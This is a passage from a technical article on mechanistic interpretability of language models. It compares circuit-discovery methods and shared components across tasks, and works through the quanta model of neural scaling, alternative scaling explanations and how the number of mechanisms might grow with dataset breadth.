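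The contrast between components and neurons also appeared with another attribution method, RelP, which calculates the gradients differently. But changing the method altered the component-level circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Several circuits for one subject

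Components that recur on most prompts may still be replaceable. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a search to find alternative circuits for the same MMLU subject in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 attention heads and MLP blocks in total. A circuit qualified if its output was close enough to the full model's, and if removing any single component made it no longer close enough.

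| Subject | Circuits found | Median components per circuit | Components used in any circuit | Components used in all circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

These circuits overlap far less than the high reuse figure might suggest, but the two studies measure different things. Attribution ranks components by their effect in the intact model, and large MLP blocks tend to rank highest. Tsui and colleagues reward their search for finding circuits that its other attempts don't cover, which steers it toward substitutes. A component can matter in the intact model even if the other components can do the task without it.

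### When shared components change roles

The same component may also do different things in different tasks. Li and Subramani found that only three attention heads belong to all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition prompts and 47% to the names in IOI.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested such changes while keeping the information in the prompt fixed. Their prompts state whether each of three arrows between made-up places is present, then ask about the arrow in Fact 1 or Fact 2. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal state between the two questions and added it to the state before layer 12. The model then answered as if the question were about Fact 2, although the written question was still about Fact 1.

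In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit (and the reverse edit, from Fact 2 to Fact 1) changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts had different answers, and left it unchanged on all 512 where they had the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The edit also changed what individual heads respond to. In Gemma, one late head's output depended almost entirely on Fact 1 before the edit. When Mohapatra and Bassett changed that fact from absent to present, the average squared change in the head's output was 16.4. Changing Fact 2 the same way gave 0.2. After the edit, the figures were 0.1 for Fact 1 and 16.7 for Fact 2. A list of important heads could therefore stay the same while the information they carry changes completely.

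How one head affected another also depended on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted how a late head would respond to a change in an earlier head, using measurements from the model either before or after the edit. Compared with averaging both sets of measurements, using the set from the matching state reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

These results don't necessarily mean that each head has several roles. We could describe the late head as having one role, carrying whichever fact the question asks about, with only its input changing. The same may be true of name mover 9.9 in IOI. Each of the two heads that Mohapatra and Bassett tested also contributes little to the switch in the answer. Restoring either head's output from before the edit reversed less than 2% of the shift.

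In other cases, a head's effect on the answer reverses. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head that helps a model name antonyms but works against the right answer in two rule-following tasks.

Changing only the wording of a prompt may be less disruptive. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that two prompting styles share an average of 73% of the heads that represent the task. These heads also produce the same outputs in both styles, which is stronger evidence of a shared computation than the overlap is.

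Conversely, different sets of heads can share a computation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads that make a model favour material already in its prompt. Searches on different relations find different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly include a core that works across relations.

### Explaining prompts one at a time

Researchers who find single-prompt circuits can group them afterwards, as Franco and colleagues did for IOI and Rai and colleagues did with attribution scores, instead of deciding in advance which prompts belong together. They can also study a model's mistake without averaging it with correct answers.

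However, astronomy as a whole may not have a compact circuit even if each question does. Wu and Barez used 152 astronomy questions. If the 5,000 edges in each question's circuit were chosen at random, the circuits together would include about 86% of the model's edges. If half of each circuit were shared by all the questions and the rest were random, they would still include about 63%. The real total depends on how much the circuits overlap. Measuring how that total grows as questions are added would show whether astronomy has a compact circuit.

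Researchers also can't tell whether an edge in a single-prompt circuit is part of a general mechanism or specific to that prompt's wording unless they test the circuit on other prompts.

The circuits also take more work to find and read. Best-of-N sampling with nine paraphrases took about 132 seconds per astronomy question, compared with 9.5 seconds for EAP-IG alone. Wu and Barez note that people struggle to inspect even hundreds of edges. Feature circuits are hard to read too. Birardi and Paulo (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that these circuits can have thousands of nodes even for short prompts. They group features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group features by their inputs and effects, then have a language model describe each group.

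A compromise is to explain one fact using several phrasings. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores each feature on *m* phrasings, discards features that change in inconsistent directions, and combines the remaining scores as

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\Phi(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\Phi(p)$ is the feature's score on phrasing *p*. A low ρ rewards features that recur, while a high ρ rewards features that change strongly on any one phrasing. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Their ordinary averages are equal. With ρ = 1/2, the combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the recurring feature ranks higher. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, so the feature specific to one phrasing ranks higher. Reporting both scores keeps features that matter for only one wording visible, while still showing which ones recur.

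## The quanta model and the number of mechanisms to expect

Nobody has measured how quickly the circuits for individual astronomy questions add up, but a theory about why larger language models predict text better gives some idea of what to expect. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain how average loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, can fall smoothly as models get larger while some abilities appear quite suddenly at a particular size.

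They suggest that models learn in discrete pieces, called quanta. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, runs an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. The theory has three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model simply gets further down the list.
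3. The frequency with which predictions need a quantum follows a power law, which means that it falls in proportion to a fixed power of the quantum's place in the list.

Each new quantum then causes a small jump in performance, and an average over thousands of jumps looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that has this structure by design. It consists of 500 parity subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each one, the network must determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd or even number of 1s. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell approximately as a power law. The mechanism can therefore produce smooth scaling, but it's much less certain that it explains scaling in language models.

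### From frequencies to loss

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. By the third hypothesis, the probability that a random prediction needs quantum *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Dividing by ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that each prediction needs only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

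$$L_n = a\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k + b\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k.$$

The last sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the model lacks. Replacing it with an integral gives

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

so the uncovered share falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss falls with the same exponent as the model grows.

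This gives a way to estimate α for text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.083 to the six smaller models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the curve.

With α rounded to 0.08, a thousand quanta leave $1{,}000^{-0.08}/(0.08 \times 13.1) \approx 55\%$ of predictions uncovered. Halving any uncovered share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many quanta. That factor is nearly 6,000 here and would be 2 if α were 1.

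| Quanta learned | Uncovered if α = 0.08 | Uncovered if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 0.00006% |

### The exponent within one task

With an exponent of 0.08, no small set of mechanisms could account for most of what a model does with text in general. But a single task can have only a few mechanisms even if text as a whole has endlessly many. If text consists of many tasks with exactly ten mechanisms each, and the frequencies of the tasks follow the power law, then the frequencies of all the mechanisms follow it too, even though ten circuits would completely cover any one task.

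The frequencies in a circuit study also depend on how the prompts were chosen. Ordinary text mentions France far more often than Nauru, but a dataset of capitals may include each country once. If each prompt needs its own stored fact, all the facts are equally common, so covering half of the prompts takes half of the facts and the frequencies don't follow a power law.

Another problem is that the loss exponent mostly reflects predictions that models make badly. In the Pythia models, tokens with a loss near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average, which came mainly from tokens with a loss of around 5 to 10 bits. Most circuit studies use prompts that the model gets right, so the exponent may be a poor guide to the number of mechanisms the model uses on them.

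### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also looked for individual quanta in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, resembles the later method of grouping prompts by attribution scores, but compares weights instead of edges.

1. Collect 10,000 tokens from ordinary text that the model predicts correctly with a probability above about 90%. Leave out tokens that it could get right by copying a phrase from earlier in the text.
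2. For each token, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
3. Scale every gradient to the same length and measure the angle between each pair. Two predictions that rely on the same module should have gradients that point in similar directions.
4. Group the tokens with spectral clustering, an algorithm that works from a table of pairwise similarities.

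Many of the 400 groups, though not all, had an intelligible theme. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence, so the predicted tokens were different numbers. Most groups involved a single token, but usually for a consistent reason. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "A few moments later".

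These groups contain examples of behaviour, but the method doesn't identify the components that produce it. It also puts each token in one group, as if each prediction needed only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of at only one. They call such predictions polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. A smooth underlying process would also fit these loss curves.

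If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law. An exponent of 0.083 for the loss implies a slope of −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and regard the match as encouraging but very rough.

A slope of −1.24 means an α of 0.24, but an error of 0.2 in the slope makes the plausible range for α at least 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the uncovered share would take 33 million times as many quanta if α is 0.04, and about five times as many if it is 0.44. The method also gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, where the true value was −1.4. We therefore can't tell from the group sizes whether a manageable number of mechanisms would cover most text.

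### One scaling law, several explanations

The exponent estimated from the loss is uncertain too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) cites fits to DeepMind's Chinchilla models with an exponent of 0.34 or 0.35. These fits include a constant for loss that no model can remove, as the derivation requires. Michaud and colleagues seem to have fitted their 0.083 without such a constant, which would make the exponent too low. With an α of 0.34, a thousand quanta would leave only 8% of predictions uncovered, and halving that share would take about eight times as many quanta.

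However, the exponent for the loss need not equal the exponent for the frequencies. Brill derives the frequencies from the structure of the data using percolation theory, which describes how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Brill treats every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. Each cluster needs one function, which Brill identifies with a quantum.

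The clusters stay separate when links are scarce, but when links are common enough, one giant cluster dominates and a single function covers most of the data. At the threshold between these cases, in six or more dimensions, the size of the *k*-th largest cluster is proportional to $k^{-2}$, so α is 1.

This seems far from the observed 0.34, but Brill notes that a model's effective capacity may not be proportional to its parameter count. If capacity is instead proportional to the width of the model's vectors, the predicted exponent for parameters is 0.387. Brill suspects that language is diverse enough to fall below the threshold, where many separate clusters exist. The experiments used simulated clusters and a simple nearest-neighbour method, so they support the mathematics but don't show that text has this structure.

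Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, obtained a loss exponent of about 0.34 in another way, by simulating their Geometry model. In this model, each skill is a direction in a network's parameter space, and moving along that direction improves the skill. With more skills than parameters, the directions have to overlap, so learning one skill can help or harm another. The simulation had 1,000 skills, with the $k$th skill used in proportion to $k^{-1}$. The original quanta model would predict an exponent of zero for the same frequencies.

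The table shows what each explanation implies about a thousand quanta if the loss exponent is about 0.34.

| Explanation | Frequency of quantum *k* | Uncovered after 1,000 quanta |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | $k^{-1.34}$ | 8% |
| Percolation, if capacity grows with width | $k^{-2}$ | 0.06% |
| Geometry model | $k^{-1}$ | 48%, if there are a million skills |

Part of the scaling law may also come from interference between features rather than from learning more skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, argues that language models represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions, and that the resulting interference adds a loss inversely proportional to the width. A wider model would then improve by representing the same features more cleanly, without learning any new ones. So we can't infer how many mechanisms a model has from even a precisely measured scaling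 law.

### Skills that compete, overlap and build on one another

The quanta model treats skills as independent. If a network learned them in parallel, each at a speed proportional to its frequency, a skill ten times rarer would take ten times as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* tested this with two unrelated parity tasks. The rarer task took only about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. The paper calls this the Domino effect and attributes it to the way common training methods rescale the gradient, which lets the skill with the strongest signal control most of each update until the network has learned it.

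In the simplest version of their theory, skills are learned one after another and each takes the same amount of training, so ten times as much training produces ten times as many skills. In the original quanta model with α = 1, it produces only about three times as many. This difference affects how many mechanisms a partly trained model should have, but not how many the task could use.

Dependence between skills has a more direct effect on the size of a circuit. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four small parity tasks and a fifth task that combined them. When the training data included all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, but none did when it included only the combined task. This is probably because networks first learn the four small parities and then combine their answers. If so, a circuit that already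 handles the four small tasks could need only one extra step to handle prompts for the combined task.

But networks don't always reuse what they could. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose that a network next learns the available computation *q* with the highest priority,

$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need it and $\kappa_q$ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. Learning a component makes its combinations easier, but a very common combination may still come first. In one experiment, some tasks built on the answer to a simpler parent task. When the dependent tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parents, the networks learned the parents first. At five times as often, they mostly learned the dependent tasks first, apparently through direct shortcuts.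 The number of mechanisms behind an ability can therefore depend on the training data as well as on the ability.

The list of mechanisms can keep growing even if they form a hierarchy. Minniti and colleagues expect language to have a few general routines, such as recognising a noun phrase, and a much larger number of specialised skills built from them. If the specialised skills become rarer at the right rate as they become more numerous, the same power law results.

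Some evidence suggests that real models learn skills in a shared order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple and combined tasks during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models, and mostly learned combined tasks after their components. Tasks that a model never learned all counted as last, which may have raised the correlation. The order was inconsistent when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's best score. These results fit a common list of skills, but favour a list in which skills depend on each other over one sorted by frequency alone.

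### Separate skills in shared neurons

A network can learn skills at separate times and still store them in the same components. In networks trained on two combined parity tasks, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable with a little retraining. They could often recover part of the other task too. The overlap varied with the network's random initialization. Additional training that pushed whole neurons towards zero separated the tasks much more cleanly.

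They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After retraining, the model did about as well whether they had removed random components or those with the lowest attribution scores. This suggests that the model has no clear set of Python neurons, although retraining may have rebuilt much of what the pruning removed.

The success of the quanta model on artificial data doesn't rule out overlap between mechanisms. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) compares ordinary networks with a simplified model whose skills are fully separate. The skills in the ordinary networks aren't separate, but the learning curves look much the same, because the weights that matter for common skills change much faster than those that matter for rare ones. Sudden, well-spaced improvements therefore can't show that each skill has its own circuit. If mechanisms share neurons,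 the combined circuit will grow more slowly than the number of mechanisms.

### What counts as one quantum

Circuit researchers would also need a rule for counting quanta. A quantum is defined as indivisible, but the definition includes no test for whether a set of components is one module or several. The 26 heads for IOI could be one quantum, because together they find the right name, or several, because induction heads and previous-token heads are useful in other tasks. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta, but two researchers could list different quanta for the same network.

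Minniti and colleagues link quanta more closely to circuits. They define quanta as reusable computations and treat these as proxies for the circuits that implement them. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They recorded how much each training update helped each prediction, then split these records into units that are either active or inactive on a given prediction.

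The number of units Minniti and colleagues found depended on when they stopped splitting. They got 13 when they required each new unit to explain at least 3% of the original variation in its layer, and 22 in a finer analysis. A program they wrote for the same task has 20. A substitute model built from the 13 units predicted the same next token as the transformer 84.7% of the time. The researchers have not yet tested whether the units stay the same across training runs, or tried the method on natural language.

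If even number names don't have a definite count, a statement such as "this task has 40 mechanisms" means little without a stated resolution. Growth in the count is easier to compare, because researchers can keep the resolution fixed, add more varied prompts and record how the count changes.

### Counting mechanisms as the dataset grows

For circuit discovery, the quanta model predicts that the count should keep rising as the dataset gets broader, with each new mechanism covering fewer prompts than the last. Its account of learning also suggests how fast. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. In the same way, a discovery method presumably needs some minimum number of prompts, τ, to detect a mechanism. A dataset of *D* prompts contains about $Dp_k$ that use mechanism *k*, so the number of detectable mechanisms is roughly

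$$n \approx \left(\frac{D}{\tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The table gives the result for τ = 10, along with the share of prompts that the detected mechanisms cover.

| Prompts | Mechanisms if α = 1 | Prompts covered | Mechanisms if α = 0.08 | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 92% | 6 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 98% | 55 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 77 | 99% | 467 | 42% |

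With 1,000 prompts, about the size of many circuit studies, a count of mechanisms can't distinguish a task that a few circuits nearly cover from one that they barely cover. The share of prompts those circuits don't cover would show the difference. But clustering methods such as *k*-means assign every prompt to a group, so researchers would have to test each group's circuit on its individual prompts to find the ones that don't belong.

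The new prompts also have to add new content, because a hundred thousand sentences from one IOI template may use no more mechanisms than a thousand do. Researchers also should not count each distinct set of edges as a new mechanism, because search noise alone could then keep the total rising.

A plateau could have several causes. The task may have a limited number of mechanisms, in which case the power law for text doesn't extend to it. The prompts may have stopped becoming more varied. The model may have reached its limit, since a finite model can only have learned a finite part of the list, and its accuracy should then be poor on the rarer prompts. Large units can also produce a plateau, as whole MLP blocks do for stored facts.

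The strongest evidence for a compact set of mechanisms would therefore be a plateau at the level of neurons or features as prompts become more varied, while the model still answers them correctly. The circuits found before the plateau should also remain faithful on new prompts. Even a small number of mechanisms could require a large circuit. In Brill's giant cluster, a single function covers most of the data, but a model may need many parameters to approximate it well.
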